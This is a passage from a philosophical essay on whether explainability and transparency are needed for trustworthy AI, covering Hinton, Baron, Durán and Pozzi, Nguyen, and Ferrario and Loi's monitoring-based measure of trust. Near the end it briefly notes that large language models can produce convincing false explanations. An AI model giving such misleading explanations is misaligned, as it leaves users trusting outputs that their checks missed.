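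### Hinton's surgeon

In 2020 Hinton asked his Twitter readers to suppose they had cancer and had to choose between an AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works but has a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. The AI surgeon would cure ten more patients in every hundred, and the human surgeon's ability to explain the operation seems a poor reason to give up those cures.

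The philosopher Alex London makes a similar argument about medicine in general, as reported in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026). Doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they worked. If hospitals now prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one, some patients' diseases will go undiagnosed.

Hinton's case is incomplete as a case about trust. A patient may choose the AI surgeon with dread, like the traveller on the rotten bridge. Her choice shows that she relies on the machine, but not that she trusts it in the philosophers' richer sense. Hinton also stipulates the cure rate, whereas a real patient would want to know who measured it, on which patients, and whether the machine would do as well on a tumour like hers. The machine's opacity makes the last question hard to answer.

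### Baron's alien device

In *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an Australian radio interview on Philosopher's Zone, the philosopher Sam Baron describes a case in which no explanation is available even in principle. You find an alien object in a field that is very good at giving you recipes that suit your tastes, and it keeps succeeding as you keep using it. Baron thinks it is perfectly fine to rely on the device, because long use supports an inference about what it will do next. He thinks an explanation would make relying on it easier but isn't required.

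So far this is again a verdict about reliance. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, extends it to trust by separating the kinds of trust that suit AI from those that do not. He distinguishes seven kinds altogether and sorts them into moderate and strong. The moderate kinds include relying on something with an unquestioning attitude, and giving it discretionary authority, much as one gives a lawyer power of attorney. The strong kinds resemble trust between people. They include trusting someone to act out of goodwill, out of moral commitment, or because they take into account that you are counting on them. The argument then runs as follows:

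1. A good record of performance can make the moderate kinds of trust appropriate, so they do not require explainability.
2. The strong kinds are appropriate only if we understand why the other party acts, so they plausibly do require explainability.
3. The strong kinds do not suit AI systems, which lack the minds that goodwill and moral commitment require.
4. Therefore explainability is not necessary for any kind of trust that suits AI.

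Baron illustrates step 2 with a friend who looks after your cat. To trust her to do it out of regard for you, you need some idea of her motives, but you don't need to know anything about her neurons. This sense of "explainability" is looser than the engineers' sense, so a complete technical account of a neural network would not by itself meet the demand in step 2. The looser sense also lets Baron agree with Wood that people are opaque. Step 3 is about the systems in general use today, as Baron told Philosopher's Zone, and a system with real goodwill would reopen the question.

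The argument therefore depends mostly on step 1. Baron says that taking an unquestioning attitude toward something is partly a matter of decision, and that people sometimes do it because constant doubt would get in the way of using the thing. But a practical reason to stop asking questions is not evidence that the answers would be good. The attitude is appropriate only if the thing's record of performance justifies it.

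### Fan's reply and Robertson's defence

In *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025), Ning Fan replies to Baron that opacity disqualifies a system from being trustworthy. This might be because opacity deprives us of evidence that the system is reliable, but other evidence could fill that gap, such as the long record of success Baron suggests. Alternatively, opacity might be a defect whatever the evidence. But then it would also disqualify the clerk who reads cheques, and Fan would need to explain why it matters in a machine and not in her. One possible answer is that the clerk can be held accountable for her mistakes, but in that case the problem would be the machine's lack of accountability, not its opacity.

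Robertson sides with Baron, whose claim holds only where there is a sound inductive basis for trust. The dispute then depends on what makes such a basis sound and whether anyone can have one without looking inside the system.

### Evidence from outside the black box

Computational reliabilism is the most developed account of how to have one. Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek proposed it in 2018 for computer simulations, and others have since applied it to medical AI. It builds on an older idea in the theory of knowledge, that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. In the computational version, an algorithm is reliable if it consistently gives scientifically valid outputs more often than not. Durán and Pozzi describe three kinds of indicator that it does:

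- Technical performance, which covers how the makers collected the data, wrote the code and validated the system.
- Scientific practice, which covers how far the system draws on the established theories and knowledge of its field.
- Social construction, which covers the debates, trials and independent tests through which a community comes to accept the outputs.

Durán and Pozzi's example is BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that draws on the medical literature and identified baricitinib as a promising treatment for COVID-19. Favalli and colleagues then warned that the drug increased herpes infections in certain patients, and the team using the system became more cautious about recommending it for those patients. This debate improved the justification for the result without anyone having to examine the system's inner workings.

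The indicators make computational reliabilism stricter than a test of accuracy. Buijsman considers a system that gives people a criminality score from photographs of their faces. The system might do well on a technical test, but the theory would still count it as unreliable, because expert knowledge suggests that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality.

Durán and Pozzi also raise two objections. First, suppose a cancer system nearly always agrees with human oncologists but classifies one patient who has cancer as healthy. The system is still reliable by the definition, but the definition does not settle whether her doctors may go on using it as before. Second, people rarely have every relevant indicator, so the few they have may count for too much, a problem Durán and Pozzi call the tyranny of the few. They offer computational reliabilism as an account of reliance only,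 and discuss separately what trust requires beyond reliance.

### The regress of explanations

Opening the black box has its own difficulty. Durán and Pozzi describe Qualitative Input Influence, a tool that measures how much each input contributed to a classifier's decision. In one example, the classifier put a 23-year-old man, Mr X, in the low-income group despite his $14,000 in capital gains. This was surprising because only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 had a low income. The tool attributed the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, and not to his ethnicity or country of origin.

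That is reassuring only if the report is faithful to the classifier. The tool might be biased, or miss an important mechanism, or favour the bank that uses it. Someone could check it with another explaining tool, but the same doubt would apply to that one. Durán and Pozzi write the chain as

*IP*ₙ → *IP*ₙ₋₁ → … → *IP*₂ → *IP*₁

where each *IP* is an interpretable predictor, a program that explains the one after it, and *IP*₁ explains the original system. The justification has to survive every step. The chain can end at a program simple enough for people to examine directly, but by then it may be too long to be of any practical use. Otherwise it ends at a program that people accept on faith.

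Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, suggest two tests that might give us grounds for trusting explanation tools without relying on faith. Several tools should give the same explanation in comparable contexts. Since they could all agree and be wrong, each tool must first give consistent explanations across relevantly related cases. These tests are sensible, but they justify trust in a tool by its performance, which is how a reliabilist justifies belief in the network being explained. Anyone who accepts such evidence for the tool needs a reason to reject it for the network. One possible reason is that a small tool is usually easier to test than a large network.

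The regress is a problem for explanations that engineers add to an opaque system afterwards, such as those LIME produces, but it does not weaken the case for simpler systems. A doctor can read the whole of a short checklist, so she needs no separate program to explain it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) raises the related worry that an unfaithful added explanation may produce misplaced trust in the original model.

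People may not understand an explanation even when it is faithful. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explaining as a search through networks of knowledge, and finds that the search can fail even with complete knowledge, perfect communication and shared incentives. Explainers who know more may find it harder to explain their insights. If this is right, people will sometimes need to trust AI without an explanation, however good explanation tools become.

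### How much past success proves

The only evidence for trusting Baron's device is its record, and Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that a record is not enough. He calls an appeal to past success alone "brute inductive". The record of deep learning in general does not help, partly because nobody has access to the many failed attempts to train a model. A particular model's score on data it was not trained on is much better evidence, though still limited.

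One limit of testing is that training can produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave very differently in use. Researchers call this underspecification, and the models' opacity makes it hard to tell which to discard. The other limit is that extreme events in many fields are far more common than a bell curve would suggest, so a test set may include many of the more common unusual cases and still miss most of the possible ones.

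If the alien device has produced *n* recipes without a failure, a statistical rule of thumb lets you be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 300 good dinners, that means below 1%. But this holds only if future requests are like past ones. If you have only asked for winter stews, you have very little evidence about what the device will do with wild mushrooms. The rule also counts all failures equally, so a bland soup counts the same as a poisonous one.

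Users can check the device's output before relying on it, which they cannot do with riskier systems. A cook can read a recipe before making it and taste the soup before serving it, but a patient cannot check an operation in this way. Duede accepts that opacity does not matter when people can verify the outputs independently. Intuitions about the device are therefore a weak guide to Hinton's surgeon, although the two cases appear to make the same point.

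None of this means that Duede agrees with Fan. He thinks scientists can be justified in believing that deep learning models are reliable, but that this requires a different kind of justification from those we have for instruments and human experts. He objects to bare induction, and computational reliabilism requires more than that, since medical knowledge and criticism from rival scientists can expose a weakness that the test set missed. Such evidence still doesn't guarantee that a model will be reliable at a new hospital or for an unusual patient. If apt trust requires a guarantee, the necessity cases fail, but trust in any drug whose mechanism nobody knows isn't apt either.

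### When how and why matter

von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, objects that reliability is only part of what we want in moral matters. To trust someone, on his account, we need good reason to believe both that they are competent and that they will act on our behalf, which includes respecting our values. Suppose that an investor is strongly committed to fighting climate change. Her broker knows this, puts her money into coal power anyway, and earns her a good return. She may rightly feel betrayed. Von Eschenbach concludes that how and why someone does a thing matter as much as whether they do it, and that trust therefore requires transparency.

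Von Eschenbach applies this to Deep Patient, a neural network built to examine twelve years of medical records from 700,000 patients. It predicted diseases such as diabetes, schizophrenia and cancer better than simpler algorithms or people, but its researchers did not know how. He would call it reliable but hold that trust in it is not fitting. His argument is more persuasive about the risk scores that some courts use. Courts are supposed to be impartial as well as accurate, and a score could predict reoffending quite well while treating some defendants unfairly.

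A broker's client needs to know where her money went, not how the broker picks shares, and a list of her holdings would show her. Similarly, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people can detect discrimination without an explanation of the model, by looking at how a system's outcomes are distributed. This works for groups, but less well for a single defendant who wants to know whether something was wrongly counted against him in his score, because other people's outcomes do not settle that.

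Von Eschenbach's reasoning also has a gap. His definition of trust asks for good reason to believe that the other party will act on our behalf, but he defends transparency by saying that without it we cannot be *sure*. We often have good reason to believe things we are not sure of. A broker who has avoided coal for twenty years has given her client good reason to expect that she will keep avoiding it, even if she never explains why. Transparency is then one source of evidence among several, and it becomes indispensable where the others are insufficient, as they may be for the defendant.

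### A dispute about opaque AI in science

Good evidence about a system may not be enough in science, where other people depend on the result. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) starts from the widely held view that researchers have to trust one another because no member of a large team can check everything. This trust is moral and should be placed only in people who can answer for their work. Scientists may use an instrument they do not understand if someone trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. Koskinen argues that nobody can do this for opaque AI, because the system cannot take responsibility and no human understands its workings well enough to do so.

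After a first exchange, she added that scientists can make public everything their colleagues need to evaluate a conclusion, whereas the available explanations of AI outputs do not allow this. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters replies that her standard would also rule out human scientists. He gives the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. The neuroradiologist can point to the plaques, describe her training and report her past accuracy, but she cannot guarantee that nothing irrelevant influenced her. Either this is enough, and an AI system with comparable support may also meet the standard, or no scientist meets it.

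Peters is right that people would also fail a demand for full transparency. But his position supports the necessity cases less than it may seem to, because he denies that verified reliability is enough. He also wants explanations that are understandable, consistent and sufficiently faithful to what the model does. He suggests that developers test these explanations, for instance by masking a highlighted feature to see whether the model's performance drops. So he still requires some explainability, though not full transparency. The alien device is neither transparent nor explainable, and it has no developer to answer for it. Koskinen could accept a cook relying on it at home but still object to a scientist publishing its results.

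### Whether better outcomes require explanation

Defenders of opaque systems, such as Hinton, often appeal to outcomes, but Buijsman argues that in many current uses outcomes favour explanation. When a person makes the final decision, the decision can be more or less accurate than the system's advice. In a study he cites by Schemmer and colleagues, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with advice from a system that was 86% accurate. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without the advice, and when they disagreed with the system they kept their own answer 72% of the time. People can also rely on a system too much. Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters an AI assistant and found that those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, because they made less effort.

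A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of yes-or-no diagnoses and an AI system about 90%, and their errors are independent. They are both right in 72% of cases and both wrong in 2%. In 18% only the system is right, and in 8% only the doctor is. If the doctor follows the system in a fraction *f* of their disagreements, without being able to tell who is right, her final accuracy is

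0.72 + 0.18*f* + 0.08(1 − *f*) = 0.80 + 0.10*f*

If she keeps her own answer 72% of the time, as the participants in the hotel study did, *f* is 0.28 and she is right in about 83% of cases. If she always follows the system, she is right in 90%. An explanation that always showed her whether she or the system was right would raise her accuracy to 98%.

Real explanations are nowhere near that good. Buijsman acknowledges that common methods, such as feature-importance scores, have brought little or no improvement in studies, and he suspects that they don't give people any real understanding. A few explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check have worked better. He concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, outcomes give no reason to reject it. Hinton's surgeon is such a system by stipulation, since a cure rate already measures the final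 result. Buijsman's argument does not refute Hinton's case, but it does show that a reported accuracy figure seldom justifies assuming that a real situation is like it.

People may also deserve explanations for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Cheon (2025) holds that explicability serves the warranted trust of those who receive algorithmic decisions. Baron himself describes a case in which the Australian government, on the advice of an AI system, tells someone they owe a large welfare debt. That person needs to know the reasoning to challenge it. This is a strong argument for requiring explanations, but it does not make explainability part of trust, since a judge owes reasons even to a defendant who trusts the court completely.

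### The properties that remain

If the necessity cases succeed, explainability and transparency drop out of the formula for trustworthiness, which becomes

*W* ⇔ (*R* ∧ *M*)

where *R* is still robustness and *M* includes accuracy. This is close to Søgaard's definition, so a defender of the reductive proposal can accept every one of the cases. Regulators could still require explanations, either as evidence of the remaining properties or because people have a right to them.

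The cases even give the defender some support. The alien device is reasonable to use because of its record of good recipes, and the AI surgeon because of its cure rate. In both cases, good performance seems to be the only reason to rely on them. The soldier's case is less clear. She may trust the sergeant because his orders have kept people alive, or because she believes that he cares whether she lives. The second reason goes beyond his record, which would be the same if he cared only about promotion.

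## Cases in which checking leaves less room for trust

Some philosophers hold that inspection and trust can conflict, so that someone who checks everything no longer trusts at all. If they are right, more explainability or transparency would not always bring more trust. Cases of trust without explanation don't establish this, since they show at most that people can trust without explainability and transparency.

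Annette Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her remark with someone who trusts a colleague to drive the car straight home, but then secretly follows the whole way to make sure. By then it is hard to say any trust is left.

### The babysitter and the partner

Suppose two parents hire a babysitter, go out to dinner and watch her all evening through a hidden camera. She plays with their son and puts him to bed on time. The parents rely on her, since they have left the house. They may also trust her completely if they are watching because they miss their son, but if they are watching because they are unsure that she will look after him, they trust her very little or not at all. The camera does not change how trustworthy she is, and by the end of the evening it has given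 the parents better evidence of her trustworthiness than they would have had without it.

Suppose a man reads every message his partner sends and receives. She is faithful and has given him her password. He finds nothing, and the next evening he reads them all again. She is about as transparent as a person can be, yet he does not trust her. His reading does not make her less faithful, though it may give her a good reason to leave him. The parents might stop watching after a few good evenings, but this man may never be satisfied, however many messages he reads, because a careful, unfaithful partner would write the same ones.

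Both cases suggest that, beyond some small amount, checking whether someone will do a thing is incompatible with the attitude of trusting them to do it. Neither shows that checking destroys trust, since the man may be reading the messages because he already distrusts his partner.

Some precautions leave room for trust. The encyclopedia gives the example of a parent who lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance without trusting the teenager any less. Insurance limits the damage if the trust turns out to be misplaced, whereas following the teenager in a second car is an attempt to prevent that. By the same reasoning, a hospital could trust a diagnostic system while insuring itself against the system's errors, but not while paying a radiologist to reread every scan.

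### Oversight that changes what people do

If the babysitter knew about the camera, she might be more attentive than usual, and the parents would learn less about how she behaves when nobody is watching. She might also avoid anything that looks bad on a screen, such as letting the boy cry for two minutes when she knows he will settle.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes similar problems in public life in *Transparency is Surveillance*. He starts from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. O'Neill argued that people may be less honest if they know that everything they write will become public, as when head teachers write bland reports that tell the reader nothing. Nguyen calls this the deception argument, in which experts keep acting for their real reasons but invent others for publication.

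Nguyen thinks the damage can go further. Experts who cannot or will not deceive the public do only what they can justify to people without their training, so they stop using the knowledge that made them worth consulting. He calls this the epistemic intrusion argument. His example is Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors and for many years judged them mainly by how little they spent on overheads such as staff and administration. This measure looks sensible to donors, but charities competing for good ratings cut their spending until they had too few people to do the work.

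He still sees value in transparency, since it exposes bias and corruption. He thinks oversight is most justified when careful, well-intentioned people oversee those who are likely to be corrupt. It does the most harm when skilled, good-hearted people have to answer to inexpert or insensitive overseers.

Nguyen uses "transparency" to mean making information about one's own activities available to others, which is broader than Creel's knowledge of a program. His argument therefore applies more directly to the people who build and use AI systems than to the systems. A flu classifier gives the same diagnosis whether or not anyone has published its code. But its makers might leave out a useful laboratory value because they could not explain to patients why it was relevant, which would make the classifier easier to explain but less accurate. The reductive proposal can treat this as a conflict between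 two properties on the list and settle it with thresholds. That is harder to do with O'Neill's worry that a company required to publish explanations may publish plausible ones that have little to do with how its model works. A checklist might count those explanations as transparency.

### The climber and the rope

The parents' watching matters because of what it shows about their state of mind. Nguyen gives an account of that state in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*. He describes a form of trust that we can have towards objects as well as agents, although most philosophers have held that only agents, such as people and organisations, can be trusted in the rich sense. He accepts that there is also a form in which we look for goodwill or commitment. To trust X to do P in the unquestioning sense is to have "an attitude of not questioning that X will P". We are disposed to accept at once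 that X will do P, and also to deflect questions about it.

A novice climber may know that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use, but she still tests the rope with a little of her weight and keeps telling herself that it will hold. Halfway up the wall, she is relying on the rope for her life but does not yet trust it. An experienced climber does not think about the rope, so she can concentrate on the climb. Nguyen describes a training method of Arno Ilgner's, in which novices repeatedly jump off just above their last anchor point until they are bored, then climb a little higher and do the same. They already had good evidence that the rope would hold, but after enough falls they no longer need to think about it.

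This kind of trust allows occasional questioning. You might trust a friend about films but doubt one claim about a cast list because you have good reason to think it is wrong. You lose that trust only when any small consideration is enough to make you question what your friend says. This leaves room for the small amount of checking that seems compatible with trust, although the exact amount is left open.

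Many philosophers find it odd to speak of trusting a rope, because they think only an agent can betray us. Nguyen replies that we also feel betrayed when our memory fails or our steering suddenly stops working, because we had made these things part of how we act. Søgaard traces the feeling of betrayal to the people who vouch for a product. But a climber wondering whether to trust an old rope wants to know what has happened to that particular rope, not what its manufacturer intended.

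Baron counts the unquestioning attitude among the kinds of trust that suit AI, but the reductive proposal has trouble accounting for it. The frightened novice and the experienced climber may use the same rope and believe the same things about it. If trusting something were just relying on it because one takes it to have certain properties, both would trust the rope. A defender of the proposal must either accept that the novice trusts it or add that trust requires an absence of questioning, which is a fact about the climber rather than a property of the rope.

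### Putting a number on trust

An absence of checking may still be measurable. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, treat trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. On their account, explainability fosters trust if and only if it justifies the belief that a system is trustworthy and that belief leads the user to monitor the system less. If an explanation helps a doctor understand the system better but she checks it as much as before, it has not increased her trust.

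Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, turn this idea into a formula. Suppose you will gain *G* if the other party succeeds and lose *L* if they fail, and you plan to spend *m* on monitoring them. Let *p*(*m*) be your confidence that they will succeed, given that much monitoring. Your expected gain, before subtracting the cost of monitoring, is

*S*(*m*) = *p*(*m*)*G* − (1 − *p*(*m*))*L*

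and the account applies only where this is positive. Trust must fall as planned monitoring rises, if your view of the other party's reliability stays the same. For a given amount of monitoring, trust must rise with the expected gain. A whole family of formulas meets these conditions, and one of the simplest is

*t*(*m*) = 1 / (1 + *I*(*m*)), where *I*(*m*) = ∫₀ᵐ d*x* / *S*(*x*)

The integral adds up the planned monitoring and gives each dollar more weight where the expected gain is small. With no monitoring the integral is zero and trust is 1, which Loi and colleagues call full trust. As monitoring increases, trust falls towards 0.

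Their example is Claire, a chief executive whose team is working on a project that will bring in $150,000 if it succeeds and cost $100,000 if it fails. Without any monitoring she is 60% confident of success, so her expected gain is 0.6 × 150,000 − 0.4 × 100,000 = $50,000. Each $2,500 of monitoring adds one percentage point to her confidence, which means that each dollar of monitoring adds a dollar to the expected gain. She plans to spend $65,000. Her confidence is then 86% and her expected gain $115,000. The integral is ln(115,000/50,000), or about 0.83, and her trust is 1/1.83, or about 0.55. The same calculation for smaller amounts of monitoring gives:

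| Planned monitoring | Confidence | Expected gain | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 60% | $50,000 | 1.00 |
| $25,000 | 70% | $75,000 | 0.71 |
| $65,000 | 86% | $115,000 | 0.55 |

The score falls because Claire checks more, even though she expects to gain the same $50,000 in every row after paying for the monitoring.

The first row is a problem for the measure. Someone who does no monitoring gets a score of 1 however low her confidence is, as long as she expects to gain on balance. A climber who is terrified that her rope will snap but cannot inspect it could therefore trust it fully by this measure and not at all by Nguyen's. The score also depends on which formula one chooses from the family. Another formula gives Claire 0.43 for the same plan. Loi and colleagues suggest choosing between the formulas by asking Claire how much she trusts her team when she monitors it very little, so the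 measure depends partly on her own estimate of the trust it is supposed to measure.

Ferrario applies this approach to AI by imagining Bob, a lung specialist who uses a system that looks for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob and his colleagues are equally good at accepting its correct predictions and rejecting its mistakes. But Bob keeps consulting the documentation and interrupting other doctors for second opinions, and he has had an engineer build him an interface that shows when the system was last retrained. Ferrario concludes that Bob relies on the system less efficiently than his colleagues do, and so trusts it less. On this account, trust is useful because it saves time and effort.

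This gives defenders of the reductive proposal a way to measure the extra factor, but it measures the user's behaviour, and Bob and his colleagues trust the same system to different degrees. Ferrario uses the system's own properties only in his account of trustworthiness, which he defines as a capability that gives people reasons to rely on a system with high levels of trust. The formula can therefore still hold for trustworthiness, but the matching account of trust needs an additional factor.

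### Deliberating and trusting at the same time

*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* (2023) draws on Nguyen's account to argue that the demand for explainable AI conflicts with the demand for trusted AI. An explanation improves a decision only if the decision-maker examines the explanation critically, which means deliberating about whether to accept the system's advice. But trusting the system means putting questions about its reliability out of mind. An institution that wants its staff to use explanations and to trust the system is therefore asking them to take incompatible attitudes towards it.

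On this argument, explanations may create trust, but a doctor who has come to trust a system will tend to stop scrutinising its explanations. If the hospital was relying on her scrutiny to catch errors, it has lost a safeguard. The explanations would still be useful for tracing the cause of a malfunction, or for a patient who wants to contest a decision.

One suggested remedy is to have some people do the trusting and others the deliberating. In the arrangement Ferrario and Loi describe, patients trust the doctor and the AI system as a pair. Explainability may increase the patients' trust, though Ferrario and Loi doubt that it increases the doctor's. They acknowledge the apparent paradox that the public can trust AI only if it trusts the people who use it not to trust the AI completely. Under this arrangement no one has to trust and deliberate at once, but only because the doctor still withholds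 some of her trust.

### Checking first and trusting later

A simpler reply is that people can deliberate at one time and trust at another. The climber can inspect her rope in the morning and forget about it on the wall. Nguyen explicitly allows for this, since an unquestioning attitude may result from earlier questioning. Loi and colleagues do not count scrutiny against trust if it happens before someone decides whom to rely on. They also divide a long relationship into separate episodes, so that trust in one can lead to less monitoring in the next. Similarly, Ferrario says that the time Bob spends on the interface lowers his trust today, but that what he learns may justify checking less in future.

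On this reply, trust and transparency do not conflict in general. A system can be open to inspection when nobody is inspecting it, and past inspections can be a good reason to trust it now. Baier's comparison of trust to a fragile plant is therefore not an objection to listing transparency among the properties that make a system trustworthy.

The reply works less well for explanations that accompany every output. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher, Esi, who doubts the reliability of human memory, including her own, but never questions what she remembers having for breakfast. She still trusts her memory, because her doubts are general and she accepts her particular memories. A LIME explanation of why a classifier diagnosed one patient with flu prompts the doctor to question that particular diagnosis. If she does so for every patient, she doesn't trust the classifier in Nguyen's sense, just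 as a climber who examines the rope at every hold doesn't trust the rope. She could read the explanation only when a diagnosis surprises her, which is compatible with Nguyen's kind of trust, but then she will miss the errors that look ordinary.

Inspections also go out of date, because ropes wear out, developers retrain models, and hospitals begin to see different patients. How long an inspection remains good evidence depends largely on how robust the system is, so users of a robust system can reasonably go longer without checking it.

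Sometimes the first inspection never succeeds. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* models explanation as a search in which the explainer knows *N* concepts, *K* of which the listener also knows. The explainer tries them one at a time, looking for a shared concept from which to build a path to the new idea. If all the explainer's concepts are connected to one another, the expected number of tries is *N*/(*K* + 1). With 1,000 concepts, that is 100 tries if 9 are shared and 10 if 99 are shared. For example, a doctor would immediately understand a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees, if an engineer compared it to asking for several medical opinions. But the engineer may begin with the mathematics and run out of time.

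A listener can also rationally give up too early. Suppose there are 100 concepts to try, and the listener thinks it equally likely that 20 of them are shared or that none are. The first try has a 10% chance of success. After ten failures, the probability that any are shared has fallen to about 9%, and the next try has only about a 2% chance of success. If the effort of another try outweighs a 2% chance of getting the explanation, it makes sense to stop, even if 20 concepts are in fact shared. The listener must then trust the explainer or do without the information. Trust is worse than understanding because someone who merely accepts a result cannot easily adapt it to a new problem.

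The model assumes an honest explainer, but large language models can also produce convincing false explanations. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* warns that people who accept such explanations may ask for fewer explanations later. They would have checked before trusting, as the reply recommends, but their trust would rest on a check that missed the error.

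## Cases in which every listed property is present and trust is still missing

Sufficiency cases are meant to show that a system could have every listed property and still not deserve trust, which the cases of trust without explanation and the cases about checking do not show. The best-known sufficiency cases are about people. Some concern the claim that the listed properties make something trustworthy. Others concern the claim that trusting something means relying on it because one believes it has those properties. A case can refute one of these claims without refuting the other.

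### Kant's neighbours and the betrayal test

According to a well-known story, Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours set their clocks by it. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), remarks that if Kant had slept in one day, the neighbours might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, still less betrayed their trust. She uses the example to distinguish trust from reliance. To trust people is to depend on their goodwill towards you, whereas you can rely on their habits, their fear, or motives that have nothing to do with you. Many philosophers who reject the part about goodwill still distinguish trust from mere reliance by whether a failure would make it reasonable to feel betrayed rather than just disappointed.

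Kant's neighbours rely on him because they take his daily walk to be regular, and it is. If that is all trust amounts to, they trust him. But suppose the town also pays a bell-ringer to mark the hour of the walk, and he is exactly as punctual as Kant. One day both men oversleep, and two neighbours miss the same coach, one because he was listening for the bell and the other because he was watching for Kant. The two men had equally good records and caused the same loss, but only the neighbour who was listening for the bell has a complaint, because the bell-ringer had undertaken to keep time for the town and Kant had not.

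The example counts against any account on which trust is simply confident reliance. Karen Jones calls these accounts "risk-assessment views", and they naturally support the reductive proposal. The example does not favour Baier's own account over its rivals, because the bell-ringer may care nothing for his neighbours and ring only for his wages.

A defender of the reductive proposal can reply that the word "trust" covers two attitudes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust from affective trust. Predictive trust is relying on someone to do something and believing that they will do it. Affective trust adds the expectation that they *ought* to prove dependable and will do so for that reason, and only this kind of trust can be betrayed. Kant's neighbours have predictive trust in him, so the example does not refute a reduction of predictive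 trust. But a defender who replies this way concedes that the reduction does not cover affective trust.

The betrayal test has weaknesses. Cogley, in *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, points out that philosophers have relied on it without asking what feeling betrayed is. Betrayal and disappointment can both consist of anger, disgust or sadness, and the sadness may be equally strong in each. He argues that betrayal is distinguished by the feeling that someone has broken an important relationship. This definition keeps the test from being circular, as it would be if "betrayal" meant only the violation of trust, but it also makes the test much less useful for machines. If only someone with whom we have a relationship can betray us, most machines fail the test whatever their properties, and we cannot use it to distinguish a good system from a bad one.

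Even between people, trust can fail without betrayal, as when someone we trust lets us down purely by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that parents who lend a teenager the car, hoping to make the teenager more responsible, are open to disappointment rather than betrayal, though most philosophers still call this trust. *On the Risks of Resting Assured* (2017) also argues that someone can betray our trust without disappointing it, or disappoint it without betraying it. A reasonable feeling of betrayal is therefore good evidence of trust, but its absence is weaker evidence that there was none.

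### The employer who fears the law

Nothing in the story makes Kant untrustworthy, since the neighbours had not entrusted him with anything. The philosopher Nancy Nyquist Potter gives an example that does concern trustworthiness. A sexist employer treats his female employees well only because he believes he would otherwise face legal sanctions. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust concludes that he is reliable but not trustworthy. If the women know why he treats them well, he can disappoint them but not betray them.

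Another employer, across the street from the sexist one, treats women equally well because he respects them. Pay, promotions and manners are the same in both firms, and nobody expects the law to change. The sexist employer is transparent too, since his employees know exactly why he behaves as he does, perhaps better than the women across the street know their own employer's motives. The two employers differ only in motive. The example was aimed at the view that social constraints are enough to make people trustworthy, or, in Russell Hardin's words, that trustworthiness can be "compelled by the force of norms". It also counts against the reductive proposal, because both employers seem to score the same on a list of measurable properties.

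Baier reaches a similar verdict about an old-fashioned husband who leaves the care of his children to his wife. He can trust her as long as she shares some of his aims, even if the threat of economic hardship and of losing her children also keeps her in line. If he concludes that only fear makes her do her duties, he is merely relying on his power over her, and Baier thinks he would be sensible to give her almost no discretion. Fear works when someone has specified what to do and can check whether it is done. A law can forbid an employer to pay women less than men, for example, but it can hardly ensure that he listens to them in meetings or suggests them for better jobs.

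Philosophers who oppose the reductive proposal do not all accept this verdict. Margaret Urban Walker includes "fear of penalties for poor performance" among the motives a trustworthy person may have, because she thinks what matters is that people act as they should. Katherine Hawley holds that keeping one's commitments is enough to be trustworthy, whatever the motive. On either view, the employer may be trustworthy about his legal duties. So he is a counterexample to the reductive proposal only for someone who already thinks motives matter.

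Changing the employer's motive makes trouble for other theories. Hardin thinks that trustworthy people want to keep a relationship going and therefore treat the other party's interests as part of their own. Suppose the employer wants to keep the women around so that he can daydream about having sex with them. He will look after enough of their interests to make them stay, but ignore their interest in not being objectified, since they don't know about the daydreams. On Hardin's account, he seems to be trustworthy. In another variant, from the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the employer truly cares about the women but believes stereotypes about female intelligence, so he spares them difficult tasks that they would welcome. They may see that he means well and still not trust him.

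This last variant suggests that goodwill is not enough for trustworthiness. But it does not count against the reductive proposal, because an employer who misjudges what his staff can do lacks accuracy in part of his job.

### The confidence trickster

The standard objection to Baier's account is Richard Holton's example of a confidence trickster, who relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting her. Cogley develops the example using Bernie Madoff, the financier who defrauded his investors. Suppose Madoff has found that people are more willing to invest if they think they are helping him. He tells a kind woman that he has a great opportunity and almost enough capital, and that he and the other investors are counting on her for the rest. He correctly expects her to agree out of goodwill. But if she turned him down, he would probably shrug and look for another victim. If he complained that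 she had betrayed him, we would think him unreasonable.

If an honest friend who needed the money for a real business made the same request, the woman would be just as kind, competent and predictable as she is with Madoff. Madoff does not trust her, but the friend may well, and could reasonably feel hurt if she refused without a word. The difference lies entirely in the person relying on her, because Madoff has no claim on her kindness.

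The reductive account of trust cannot distinguish Madoff from the friend. Each relies on the woman because he believes she has certain properties, and she does have them. Adding a property to the list would not help, because she would either have it in both stories or lack it in both. A defender of the account can insist that Madoff does trust her, in the predictive sense, but must then say that a swindler and a friend have the same attitude to her.

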